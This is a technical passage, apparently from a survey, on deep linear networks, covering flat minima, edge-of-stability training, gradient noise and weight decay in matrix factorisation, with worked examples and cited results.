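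Flatness and balance are nevertheless closely connected. Josz proves that reducing the imbalance $\lVert W_1W_1^T-W_2^TW_2\rVert_F^2$ by gradient flow, starting from any global minimum, leads to a flat one. He also shows that every locally flat minimum at depth 2 is globally flat, so a search for flatter minima can't get stuck at one that is only locally flat.

### Does the flattest minimum compute a good function?

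With full-rank data, all global minima generalise equally well, so, as Kamber and Parhi point out, this setting cannot be used to test whether flat minima generalise better. The question is meaningful in matrix sensing, where many matrices fit the measurements.

Let $B_i$ now denote the measurement matrices, as in the earlier description of matrix sensing. At a perfect fit of depth 2, the trace of the Hessian is

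$$\mathrm{tr}(W_2^TRW_2)+\mathrm{tr}(W_1CW_1^T), \qquad R=\sum_iB_iB_i^T,\quad C=\sum_iB_i^TB_i .$$

For a given end-to-end matrix $W$, the smallest Hessian trace over all its factorisations is $2\lVert R^{1/2}WC^{1/2}\rVert_*$. The fit with the smallest trace therefore minimises a weighted nuclear norm, and the measurements determine the weights.

If the measurement matrices have independent random entries and there are enough measurements, $R$ and $C$ are close to multiples of the identity. The flattest fit then nearly minimises the ordinary nuclear norm, which tends to favour low rank. Ding and colleagues proved that the flattest minima recover the true matrix exactly under standard statistical assumptions. Their result covers matrix sensing, bilinear sensing, covariance matrix estimation, robust principal component analysis (which separates a low-rank matrix from sparse errors), and networks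 with one hidden layer and quadratic activations.

For matrix completion they proved only a weaker form of recovery, although their experiments suggest that exact recovery also holds. Here $R$ and $C$ are diagonal matrices that count the observed entries in each row and column, so uneven counts distort the norm. In the small example with first row $(1,2)$ and second row $(2,?)$, the flattest fit, measured by the trace, has 2 in the missing entry. Minimizing the ordinary nuclear norm would give 1, and training from small weights finds the rank-1 solution, which has 4. A 2×2 matrix is too small for recovery guarantees to apply, but this example shows that the flattest fit need not have the lowest rank.

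In regression with too few examples, the weighted norm depends only on $WX$, the network's outputs on the training inputs, so it is the same for every perfect fit. This agrees with Mulayoff and Michaeli's observation about that setting.

The preference for a small nuclear norm should persist at greater depth. For fixed weights and random measurements with independent standard Gaussian entries, the average trace is the number of measurements times $\sum_k\lVert A_k\rVert_F^2\lVert B_k\rVert_F^2$. By the bound above, the smallest value of this sum for a given $W$ increases with $\lVert W\rVert_*$ at every depth. The average alone is not enough to prove recovery from a particular finite set of measurements, because the trace for that set may differ from it. In 2023 Khashayar Gatmiry and co-authors used the trace to study flatness in deep matrix factorisation. The lower bound for the largest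 eigenvalue involves only the largest singular value of $W$, so it gives no such reason to expect a low rank.

### The rescaling objection

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and co-authors objected to the idea that flat minima generalise well, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes. A network that predicts well can therefore be at a very sharp minimum, like the scalar network with weights 4 and 1/4. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) add in *Flatness and Generalization* that rescaling can make a network that predicts badly flatter.

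The rescaling objection shows that we cannot judge a function by the flatness of one arbitrary set of weights. It is weaker against claims about the flattest minima, because rescaling cannot lower the trace of the Hessian below its minimum for that function. In matrix sensing, this minimum is the weighted nuclear norm, which differs between functions.

Vardhan and colleagues extend this reply to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, that the number of examples $n$ equals the input dimension, and that there are at least $n$ hidden units. The labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. The activation must be homogeneous of some degree $c$, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^c$. ReLU has degree 1 and the quadratic activation has degree 2.

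Perfect fits whose hidden weights are poorly aligned with the relevant directions predict badly on new data. Even after the best possible rescaling, their trace is larger than the smallest possible one by a factor of about $n^{c/(c+1)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ReLU this factor is about $\sqrt n$.

Their other main theorem shows that every perfect fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small error on new data. It assumes that the labels come from a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, that the labels contain little noise, and that the network can approximate the sum closely. Ding and colleagues' theorem for quadratic activations is a special case, with no noise and no approximation error.

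With other data, some of the flattest fits can predict badly. Vardhan and colleagues cite a 2023 example by Kaiyue Wen and co-authors, in which a two-layer network with biases fits a version of exclusive-or where every input coordinate is 1 or −1. The proof relies heavily on this discrete distribution, so the example does not contradict the theorems for Gaussian inputs.

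## From 2021: what large steps and gradient noise select

Under gradient flow, training can end at a minimum of any sharpness. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and their size limits how sharp a minimum it can settle at. Near a minimum $w^*$ the gradient is approximately $H(w-w^*)$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^* \approx (I-\eta H)(w_t-w^*).$$

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, the deviation shrinks. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor is below −1, so the deviation changes sign and grows at every step. A minimum is therefore unstable when its sharpness is above $2/\eta$, and gradient descent can end there only from an exceptional starting point.

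In the scalar network of depth 2 with weights $a$ and $b$ and target 1, the sharpness at a minimum is $a^2+b^2$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 can be stable at a minimum only if the sharpness is at most 4, so both weights must have absolute values between 0.52 and 1.93.

### The edge of stability

Classical optimisation theory uses the same threshold as a rule for choosing the step size. If no curvature exceeds $\beta$, the "descent lemma" guarantees that a step lowers the loss by at least

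$$\frac{\eta(2-\eta\beta)}{2}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 .$$

With $\eta<2/\beta$ the loss falls at every step, and beyond that limit the guarantee disappears. On a quadratic loss, larger steps make training diverge.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and co-authors reported that neural networks trained by gradient descent typically break this rule. Sharpness rises during training until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, a regime they called the edge of stability. In their experiments, crossing this limit did not make training diverge, and the loss went up and down over short periods but fell over long ones. Training itself raised the curvature to the limit set by the step size, whereas the older theory treated curvature as a given to which the user adapts the step size.

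Training can cross the limit and recover, as in the scalar network with target 1 and step size 0.2, where the limit is 10. Training starts at $(4,\,0.26)$, close to the minimum $(4,\,0.25)$, whose sharpness is 16.06. Over the first seven steps, the error $ab-1$ changes sign at every step and grows from 0.04 to −5.8, at first roughly doubling in size each time, and the loss reaches 16.7. The eighth step takes the weights to about $(0.64,\,1.33)$, and they then converge to about $(0.73,\,1.38)$, where the sharpness is 2.4.

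### The largest step at each depth

No global minimum has a sharpness below $L\,s_1^{2-2/L}$ when the inputs are whitened and the layers are wide enough, as Mulayoff and Michaeli proved. Together with the stability limit, this gives the largest step size with which gradient descent can settle at any global minimum:

$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{2}{L\,s_1^{\,2-2/L}} .$$

For a target whose strongest mode has strength 8, the values are as follows.

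| Depth | Lowest sharpness | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 0.022 |

For a weak target, depth can raise the limit instead. With $s_1=0.1$, the largest step is 2 at depth 1, 10 at depth 2 and 14.4 at depth 3.

The same formula predicts when a linear network will not reach the edge of stability. In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the sharpness stopped rising at $L\,s_1^{2-2/L}$ if this value was below $2/\eta$. They compare this with Cohen and co-authors' observation that sharpness rises only mildly in shallow networks and on simple datasets.

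### Escaping from a sharp minimum

Kamber and Parhi used their exact formula for the sharpness to test the stability limit in matrix factorisation. They drew three random Gaussian layers, with widths 20, 20, 20 and 10, and used their product as the target, so that these layers were a known global minimum. They then started gradient descent about $10^{-12}$ away from that minimum, displaced along the top eigenvector of the Hessian.

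With step sizes up to $2/\lambda_{\max}$, gradient descent returned to the minimum. With larger steps, it moved away from the minimum, the loss rose sharply, and training eventually converged to a different minimum unless the step was very large. The deviation from the original minimum takes time to become visible. If $\eta\lambda_{\max}=2.2$, for example, it grows by 20 per cent per step and takes about 150 steps to go from $10^{-12}$ to 1. Kamber and Parhi repeated the experiment with matrices at depth 2 and with scalar targets at depths 4 and 20.

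The direction of the perturbation matters in the stable runs because a random perturbation almost surely has a component along the flat directions. Gradient descent does not remove that component, so it would converge to a neighbouring minimum instead of the original one. The runs confirm that gradient descent cannot stay at minima sharper than the stability limit allows, but the limit alone does not determine where it goes next.

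### Why large steps reduce the imbalance

Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared weights of a scalar network. A finite step changes it by an amount we can calculate exactly. As before, $p$ is the product of the weights, $m$ the target and $p_{ij}$ the product without $w_i$ and $w_j$. The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, as they do in gradient flow, and the terms in $\eta^2$ give

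$$\left(w_i^2-w_j^2\right)_{\text{new}} = \left(w_i^2-w_j^2\right)\left(1-\eta^2(p-m)^2p_{ij}^2\right).$$

The imbalance therefore shrinks whenever the error is nonzero and $\eta\,|p-m|\,|p_{ij}|$ is below $\sqrt2$. With small steps the change is negligible, because the error vanishes before the $\eta^2$ terms add up to much. In the example that started at $(4,\,0.26)$, the error grew large enough to reduce the imbalance from about 16 to 1.4, so training ended at a much flatter minimum.

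If the step is too large for even the flattest minimum to be stable, the error never settles at zero and the imbalance keeps shrinking. Ghosh and colleagues prove this shrinkage for a mode of strength $s$ in a network of any depth, for step sizes between $2/S$ and $2\sqrt2/S$, where $S=L\,s^{2-2/L}$ is the balanced sharpness for that mode. Their proof assumes that the last layer starts at zero and the others at a sufficiently small multiple of the identity.

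This suggests starting training with a large step size, so that the weights oscillate towards balance, and then switching to a smaller one so that they settle there. Ghosh and colleagues credit this trick to earlier work by Lei Chen and Joan Bruna.

Training can also reach flat minima without oscillating. With whitened inputs, gradient flow from tiny weights ends near balanced weights if it reaches a global minimum, and balanced minima are among the flattest. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024), by Pierre Marion and Lénaïc Chizat, argues that such a bias exists in regression.

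### Two values for each strong mode

Once the layers are balanced, the simplest lasting oscillation is between two values. At depth 2, one step takes the product $p$ to $p\,(1-\eta(p-m))^2$. Two different values that map to each other must satisfy

$$p+p' = m+\frac1\eta, \qquad pp'=\frac1{\eta^2},$$

which has real solutions only if $\eta m\ge1$. This is exactly where the balanced minimum, with sharpness $2m$, reaches the stability limit. With $m=1$ and $\eta=1.1$, the product alternates between 0.66 and 1.25, and any small remaining imbalance shrinks by a fifth every two steps.

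In a matrix network with aligned layers, each mode follows its own scalar equation. Ghosh and colleagues show that if $2/\eta$ lies between the balanced sharpness of mode $q$ and that of the next weaker mode, the $q$ strongest modes alternate between two values and the network fits all the others exactly.

They tested this with a 50×50 target of rank 3 whose singular values were 10, 9.5 and 9. The network had depth 3 and an initial weight scale of 0.01. The formula $S=3s^{4/3}$ gives these ranges:

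| Step size | Modes that keep oscillating |
|---|---|
| below 0.0309 | none |
| 0.0309 to 0.0331 | 10 |
| 0.0331 to 0.0356 | 10 and 9.5 |
| just above 0.0356 | 10, 9.5 and 9 |

The simulations followed this pattern, and larger steps gave wider oscillations. In the range where only the strongest mode should oscillate, the second also oscillated for a while before settling. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the layers were still unbalanced at that stage, so the nearby minima were sharper than the balanced one.

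At depth 2, training from nearby balanced weights converges to the two-value oscillation only when $\eta m$ is between 1 and $\sqrt5-1\approx1.24$. At larger steps, the oscillation takes four values, and further period doublings lead to chaos. The theorem's stated range of step sizes extends well past this limit, where the two-value orbit still exists but training no longer converges to it.

The theorem also depends on the layers being aligned. With a step of 0.0325 in the 50×50 example, the stability limit is 61.5. At the balanced minimum, the direction that mixes the two strongest modes has a Hessian eigenvalue of 62.5, so it is unstable too. Aligned weights never move along this direction, but the analysis does not cover slightly misaligned weights.

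Ghosh and colleagues supported the assumption of alignment with a proposition that Kamber and Parhi have since refuted. It concerns moments when the singular vectors of all the layers have zero velocity under gradient flow, and it states that the layers must then be aligned with each other and with the target. The counterexample, which the language model GPT-6 Astra suggested, has depth 2:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\5/2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

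The gradient for each layer has the same singular vectors as the layer, so the first step changes only the singular values. But the singular vectors of $W_1$ point along the axes, and those of $W_2$ point along the diagonals. After a step of size 0.1, the gradients no longer have the same singular vectors as the layers, and the layers' singular vectors begin to turn. Singular vectors with zero velocity at one moment can therefore move later, contrary to what Ghosh and colleagues concluded.

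The converse of the proposition is true, because aligned layers stay aligned. The oscillation results for identity-like starts rely only on the converse, so the counterexample does not affect them. But the counterexample invalidates the argument that training from other starts must reach alignment once the singular vectors stop turning.

### Similar sharpening, different oscillations

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for the link between simple tasks and mild sharpening in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer network on subsets of CIFAR-10. The sharpness stayed below $2/\eta$ with 100 or 200 images and reached that limit with more than 1,000. They also fitted an image-generating network to a single picture. Smooth pictures led to low sharpness, while pictures with fine detail brought the network to the edge of stability. In a linear network, the strength of the strongest mode plays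 the role that task complexity plays in these experiments, although they acknowledge that the comparison does not fully explain mild sharpening.

Linear and nonlinear networks oscillate differently. Nonlinear networks often show "catapults", where the loss jumps and training then settles in a flatter region. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to landscapes with many valleys and to directions of negative curvature that remain late in training. In a linear network beyond the stability limit, every global minimum is too sharp to be stable, so the weights can oscillate around the balanced minima indefinitely. An earlier theory by Alex Damian and co-authors explains how sharpness falls back below $2/\eta$ in general networks, but its assumptions do not hold exactly for linear ones.

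### Where large steps converge from

The oscillation theorem concerns steps too large for any minimum to be stable. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, give the complete answer for smaller steps in a network of depth 2 with one input and one output. Its weights are two vectors $u$ and $v$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(u^Tv-y)^2$. If $\eta|y|<1$, gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every point inside the region

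$$\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-\eta y\,u^Tv \;<\; \frac4\eta-\eta y^2 ,$$

and from almost no point outside it. The region is an ellipsoid.

At a global minimum, $\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the sharpness $\lambda$, and the condition becomes $\eta<4/\lambda$. Training that starts very close to a minimum stays nearby if $\eta<2/\lambda$. If $\eta$ is between $2/\lambda$ and $4/\lambda$, it leaves and almost always converges to another minimum, as long as $\eta|y|<1$. If $\eta>4/\lambda$, it fails to converge. For the weights $(4,\,0.25)$, the two thresholds are 0.125 and 0.249.

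Near the boundary of the region, the choice of minimum becomes unpredictable. Any small ball around a boundary point contains starting points that converge to minima in every range of sharpness between the lowest possible value, $2|y|$, and $2/\eta$. The set of starting points for each range has positive volume, so random initialisation can lead to any of these ranges. The ball also contains starting points, with total volume zero, that converge to the saddle at the origin or to arbitrarily sharp minima.

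This happens because the update folds weight space over itself. If both weights of the scalar network equal $x$, one step takes $x$ to $(1+\eta y)x-\eta x^3$. A cubic can take the same value at three different points, so repeated steps stretch, fold and mix nearby starting points. The number of distinguishable trajectories over $N$ steps grows at least about as fast as $3^N$. Liang and Montúfar also show that, in the scalar network, any continuous function that every step conserves must be constant, so gradient descent has no continuous counterpart to the imbalance that gradient flow conserves.

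These findings and the result that large steps lead to the flattest minima apply to different step sizes, so they do not conflict. When $\eta|y|$ is below 1, some minima are stable and training stops at one of them, possibly far from balanced, although the stability limit still rules out the sharpest minima. When $\eta|y|$ is slightly above 1, no minimum is stable, and the persistent oscillation removes the imbalance.

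A penalty on the squared weights makes the boundary itself irregular. Liang and Montúfar prove that, up to symmetry, the boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself, and they estimate its fractal dimension at 1.249. Near the boundary, tiny changes determine whether training converges and whether it reaches the closest or the farthest global minimum. According to *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026), all the penalised minima of the scalar network have the same Hessian eigenvalues for almost every target, so which one training reaches does not affect sharpness.

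The unpredictability also appeared in a ReLU network of depth 3 that Liang and Montúfar trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. They varied only the step size and kept the initial weights fixed. For moderately large steps, the final sharpness was close to $2/\eta$. For larger steps, slight changes in step size made it jump between almost all values below $2/\eta$. For matrices, their proofs cover only depth 2 and only initial weights that satisfy certain orthogonality conditions, such as multiples of the identity.

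### Noise from individual examples

Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one example or a small batch. The calculation for large steps also shows how the resulting gradient noise affects the imbalance. In the scalar network of depth 2, let $g$ be the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the product $ab$. A step on that example multiplies the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$.

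With noisy labels, $g$ stays nonzero for individual examples even when the network computes the best linear function, so the imbalance can shrink without oscillation. If every input is 1 or −1, the label noise has variance 1 and $\eta=0.01$, each step reduces the imbalance by 0.01 per cent on average, and halving it takes about 7,000 steps.

Liu Ziyin and co-authors observed that runs of stochastic gradient descent in deep matrix factorisation all ended at the same sharpness, even when the size of the starting weights, and so the initial sharpness, varied widely. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* and derived a formula for the final sharpness.

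They start from earlier results that stochastic gradient descent with small steps approximately minimises

$$\ell + \frac\eta4\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell_{\text{batch}}\rVert^2 ,$$

where the average runs over random batches. All global minima have the same $\ell$, so the second term decides between them, and training drifts to the minima where the batch gradients fluctuate least. If the network fits every example exactly, all these gradients are zero and the term selects nothing.

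At depth 2 with whitened inputs, we can compare the fluctuation of the single-example gradients with the trace of the Hessian. Let $\Sigma_\epsilon$ be the covariance of the label noise, which is independent of the inputs. At a global minimum the two quantities are

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\epsilon)\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+d_0\,\mathrm{tr}(W_2^T\Sigma_\epsilon W_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_L\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+d_0\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

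If the noise is equally strong in all outputs and uncorrelated between them, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian, and the noise selects the minimum with the smallest Hessian trace. The weights at this minimum are balanced only when the network has as many inputs as outputs.

If some outputs are noisier than others, the two quantities have different minimisers. The fluctuation then penalises last-layer weights that feed the noisy outputs more than those that feed the quiet ones. Xu and colleagues work out the case where the target is the 2×2 identity. With noise of standard deviation 1 in the first output, their formulas give these values at depth 2:

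| Noise in the second output (standard deviation) | Trace of the Hessian | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 145.7 | 72.1 |

The flattest minimum has a trace of 8 and a largest eigenvalue of 2 in every row. When the noise is uneven across outputs, training moves away from this minimum, even if it starts there. Xu and colleagues conclude that stochastic gradient descent has no built-in preference for flat minima in this model. They point out that earlier theories of label noise considered networks with one output, where this unevenness cannot occur. Their general theorem covers any depth and any input covariance.

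In their experiments, uneven label noise also led to a larger Hessian trace in fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, for both regression and classification. For linear networks, they tested the cause by switching to full-batch gradients partway through training, which stopped the sharpening. They suggest that language models might sharpen for a similar reason, since common words like "the" are far more predictable than nouns and verbs, but they did not test this on text.

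The theory applies to small steps and predicts where training ends, not how long it takes. In the experiments, sharpness stopped rising with the unevenness of the noise once the noise was very uneven, which Xu and colleagues attribute to runs that were too short. The theory also doesn't account for the edge of stability. The sharpness of any minimum it predicts must still be below the stability limit, so the last row of the table would require steps smaller than 0.028. Xu and colleagues also note that very large steps might suppress the drift towards sharp minima.

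### Counting the factorisations of a matrix

A different approach weighs each end-to-end matrix by how many weight settings produce it. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, consider square layers and balanced weights. A full-rank matrix $W$ then has a whole family of balanced factorisations, which differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layers. They define the entropy of $W$ as the logarithm of the volume of this family. If the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $W$ are distinct, the entropy is

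$$S(W)=c+\frac12\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^{2/L}-\sigma_j^{2/L}} ,$$

where $c$ depends only on the width and depth. Each fraction is also the Hessian eigenvalue for a mixed pair of modes at a balanced minimum with target $W$. For 2×2 matrices at depth 2, the family consists of two circles in weight space, each of length $2\pi\sqrt{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$, and the fraction is $\sigma_1+\sigma_2$.

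Menon and Yu then add random motion along these families. On average, this makes $W$ drift towards matrices with larger families, so that it follows the gradient flow of the free energy

$$F_\beta(W)=\ell(W)-\frac1\beta S(W)$$

instead of the loss, with a large $\beta$ for weak noise. This adapts an idea from statistical physics, and Menon (2024), in *The geometry of the deep linear network*, presents the entropy and the noisy training equation in a single framework. The noise acts only on the hidden rotations and does not come from sampling examples. Menon and Yu say that their work does not yet include stochastic gradient descent.

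Chen, Kotwal and Menon solved the noisy equation for a class of losses that depend only on the singular values of $W$ in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (2025). For these losses, the free energy has a single equilibrium, in which all the singular values are equal. For example, the loss $\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ alone drives $W$ to zero, but for 2×2 matrices at depth 2, the entropy keeps both singular values at $1/(2\sqrt\beta)$, or 0.05 for $\beta=100$. The theorem covers the squared loss only when the target is zero, and it excludes matrix sensing.

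For matrix sensing and completion, Menon and Yu conjecture that the solutions gradient descent finds are the limits of the minimisers of $F_\beta$ as the noise vanishes. The completion problem with first row $(1,2)$ and second row $(2,?)$ shows that the conjecture needs some restriction. At depth 2, the entropy is a constant plus $\tfrac12\log(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$. As the missing entry grows, the loss stays at zero and the entropy increases without limit. The free energy $F_\beta$ therefore has no minimiser at any noise level, but training from small weights fills the blank with 4.

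## From 2022: how weight decay changes the landscape

Large steps and gradient noise influence where training ends without changing the loss. Weight decay changes the loss itself, by adding a penalty on the squared weights:

$$\ell_\mu = \ell+\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{k=1}^L\lVert W_k\rVert_F^2 .$$

The parameter $\mu>0$ sets the penalty's strength. Each step of gradient descent now also multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\mu$, hence the name weight decay. Kamber and Parhi trace the idea of shrinking weights during training to 1986, and most large networks now use it. In a deep linear network, the penalty removes most of the freedom in the global minima, but at depth 3 or more it also creates bad local minima.

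### A penalty on the singular values

The penalty depends on the weights, but some end-to-end matrices need larger weights than others. In the scalar network with product $p$, the inequality of the means gives $\sum_iw_i^2\ge L\,|p|^{2/L}$, with equality when all the weights have the same absolute value. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the corresponding minimum for a matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_i$ is

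$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=W}\ \sum_k\lVert W_k\rVert_F^2 = L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

Balanced weights attain it, because each layer has the singular values $\sigma_i^{1/L}$. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, credit the formula to 2021 work by Dai and co-authors. The formula holds for any loss that depends only on $W$, including the loss for matrix completion.

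At depth 2 the sum is the nuclear norm. At greater depth the power $2/L$ is below 1, so the penalty is no longer convex in $W$, and it weighs relatively more on small singular values. The penalty on a singular value of 0.001 is 0.1 per cent of the penalty on a singular value of 1 at depth 2, 1 per cent at depth 3 and 25 per cent at depth 10. Removing a weak mode entirely and strengthening another then incurs a smaller penalty than keeping both.

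The problem of completing the matrix with first row $(1,2)$ and second row $(2,?)$ shows the effect. The table gives $L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$ for two values of the missing entry.

| Depth | Blank 1 (singular values 3 and 1) | Blank 4 (singular value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.24 | 8.77 |
| 4 | 10.93 | 8.94 |
| 10 | 22.46 | 13.80 |

With a very weak penalty, the best solution at depth 2 fills in 1, which gives the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. From depth 3 onwards, the rank-1 completion is the exact fit with the smallest penalty. Training from small weights also finds the rank-1 completion, without any penalty.

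For very deep networks, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) expands the sum as $L$ times the rank, plus twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values, plus terms that vanish as $L$ grows. The rank therefore matters most, and the sizes of the singular values matter only when comparing matrices of equal rank. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) finds the same power in deep ReLU networks, where multiplying a function by $t$ multiplies its smallest possible penalty by $t^{2/L}$.

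### Why the origin becomes a local minimum

The penalty adds $\mu$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. At depth 2, the eigenvalues at the origin become $\mu+s_\alpha$ and $\mu-s_\alpha$ for each mode, plus copies of $\mu$ for any spare directions. The origin remains a saddle while $\mu<s_1$ and becomes the global minimum once $\mu$ reaches $s_1$.

For networks of depth 3 or more, the Hessian of the unpenalised loss is zero at the origin, so with the penalty every eigenvalue there equals $\mu$. The origin is then a local minimum for any $\mu>0$, however strong the target.

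Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved this while studying networks with one output. Their networks also multiply each hidden unit by random noise, as dropout does when it switches off random units. They found every global minimum in closed form, except for one number that solves a polynomial equation. At these minima, the middle layers have rank 1 and all their entries have the same absolute value, because the noise makes it best to spread the signal evenly over the hidden units.

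A depth-2 network collapses, meaning that the origin is its global minimum, exactly when the length of the average of $yx$, the correlation between output and input, is at most $\mu$. The width, the noise and the input covariance affect the condition only in deeper networks. With noisy hidden units, the correlation needed for a nonzero solution in these networks grows exponentially with depth.

How easily training falls into the minimum at the origin also depends on depth. In the scalar network with equal positive weights $w$, the penalised loss has zero slope where

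$$w^{L-2}(m-w^L)=\mu .$$

For small $\mu$, the smaller solution is about $(\mu/m)^{1/(L-2)}$, and weights that start below it shrink to zero. With $m=1$ and $\mu=0.0001$, this threshold is 0.0001 at depth 3, 0.01 at depth 4 and 0.32 at depth 10. So starting from tiny weights, which helps find low-rank solutions without a penalty, can stop a penalised deep network from learning anything.

Ziyin and colleagues saw something similar in tanh and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and standard random initialization. On synthetic tasks where the input and output were only weakly correlated, training got stuck at the trivial solution, while linear regression still learned. They also trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at increasing levels of weight decay. Its performance eventually fell to that of a trivial model, which never happened to a linear classifier. They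 caution that the linear theory approximates smooth networks near the origin and is less accurate for ReLU, so the ResNet result is suggestive at most.

### The penalty at which zero becomes the best solution

At depth 3 the collapse threshold takes a few lines to derive. A nonzero critical point with equal weights satisfies $m=w^3+\mu/w$. Its loss is $\tfrac12(\mu/w)^2+\tfrac32\mu w^2$, compared with $\tfrac12m^2$ at the origin. Setting the two equal gives $w^4=\mu$, and therefore

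$$m = 2\mu^{3/4}.$$

The best solution is zero when positive $m$ is below a threshold and a nonzero product when $m$ is above it. Kamber and Parhi prove the general version for any depth. At depth 3, their loss is $(m-w_1w_2w_3)^2+\tfrac{c}{3}\sum_iw_i^2$, which corresponds to $\mu=c/3$, and the threshold is about $0.88\,c^{3/4}$. With $c=4$, the best solution is zero for every positive target below about 2.5.

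At the threshold, the best product jumps from 0 to a fraction $(L-2)/(L-1)$ of the target, where $L$ is the depth. There is no jump at depth 2. The fraction is one half at depth 3 and approaches 1 in very deep networks.

Kamber and Parhi show that the best end-to-end matrix has the same singular vectors as the target matrix, so each mode becomes a separate scalar problem. The table gives the best strengths for the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$.

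| Penalty $\mu$ | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 and 0.7 | 2.79 and 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.64 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

At depth 2, the penalty subtracts $\mu$ from every mode until the mode disappears. At depth 3, it shrinks the strong mode less but abruptly removes the weak one when $\mu$ passes 0.40.

The best end-to-end matrix is unique unless a mode's strength lies exactly at the threshold, where zero and a nonzero value are equally good. Targets with such a mode form a set of volume zero. Kamber and Parhi also ran gradient descent on random targets at depths 3 and 4. The end-to-end matrix collapsed to zero once the penalty exceeded the threshold, although they had to search extensively over training settings to avoid other local minima.

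*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* compares these changes to phase transitions in physics. At depth 2 a mode fades out smoothly, like the magnetisation of a heated magnet. At greater depth the transition is abrupt and depends on the network's history. If a network of depth 3 has learned a mode of strength 1 and $\mu$ rises slowly, gradient flow keeps the mode until $\mu$ is about 0.47, although the loss would be lower without it once $\mu$ reaches 0.40. Because zero remains a local minimum for the mode, lowering $\mu$ again does not bring it back without noise or a fresh start.

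### Every critical point of the penalised loss

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, found all the critical points for whitened inputs, with no restriction on the widths or the target. Their first step is to show that every critical point is balanced. At a critical point, the gradient condition for layer $k$ is

$$A_k^TEB_k^T+\mu W_k=0 .$$

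Combining the conditions for neighbouring layers, as in the derivation of the conservation law, cancels the data terms and leaves $W_kW_k^T=W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}$.

Each mode of strength $s$ then has the same weight $w$ in every layer, where $w$ is either zero or a positive solution of $w^{L-2}(s-w^L)=\mu$. At depth 3 or more, this equation can have two, one or no positive solutions. Chen and colleagues classify the critical points as follows.

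- **Strict saddle:** some mode has the smaller of two positive solutions, or the learned modes are not the strongest ones.
- **Local minimum:** the learned modes are the strongest ones, and each has the larger of two solutions. This includes the case where the network has learned nothing. The minimum is global if every mode's weight, zero or not, is also the best choice for that mode.
- **Non-strict saddle:** the learned modes are the strongest ones, and the two solutions for one of them have merged into one.

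For the target $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ at depth 3 with $\mu=0.3$, there are nine combinations. Four of them use only zero and the larger solution.

| Strong mode | Weak mode | Penalised loss | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 5.00 | local minimum |
| larger solution | zero | 1.41 | local minimum |
| larger solution | larger solution | 1.31 | global minimum |
| zero | larger solution | 4.90 | strict saddle |

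The other five include a smaller solution and are strict saddles. The second row corresponds to the best rank-1 fit. Without a penalty, the balanced version of that fit is a non-strict saddle at depth 3, and the penalty turns it into a minimum. In the last row, the network can lower the loss by replacing the weak mode with the strong one. The formulas in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* give a curvature of −1.74 in that direction.

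Two solutions merge only if some mode has exactly the strength

$$s_i=\frac{2L-2}{L-2}\left(\frac{(L-2)\mu}{L}\right)^{L/(2L-2)},$$

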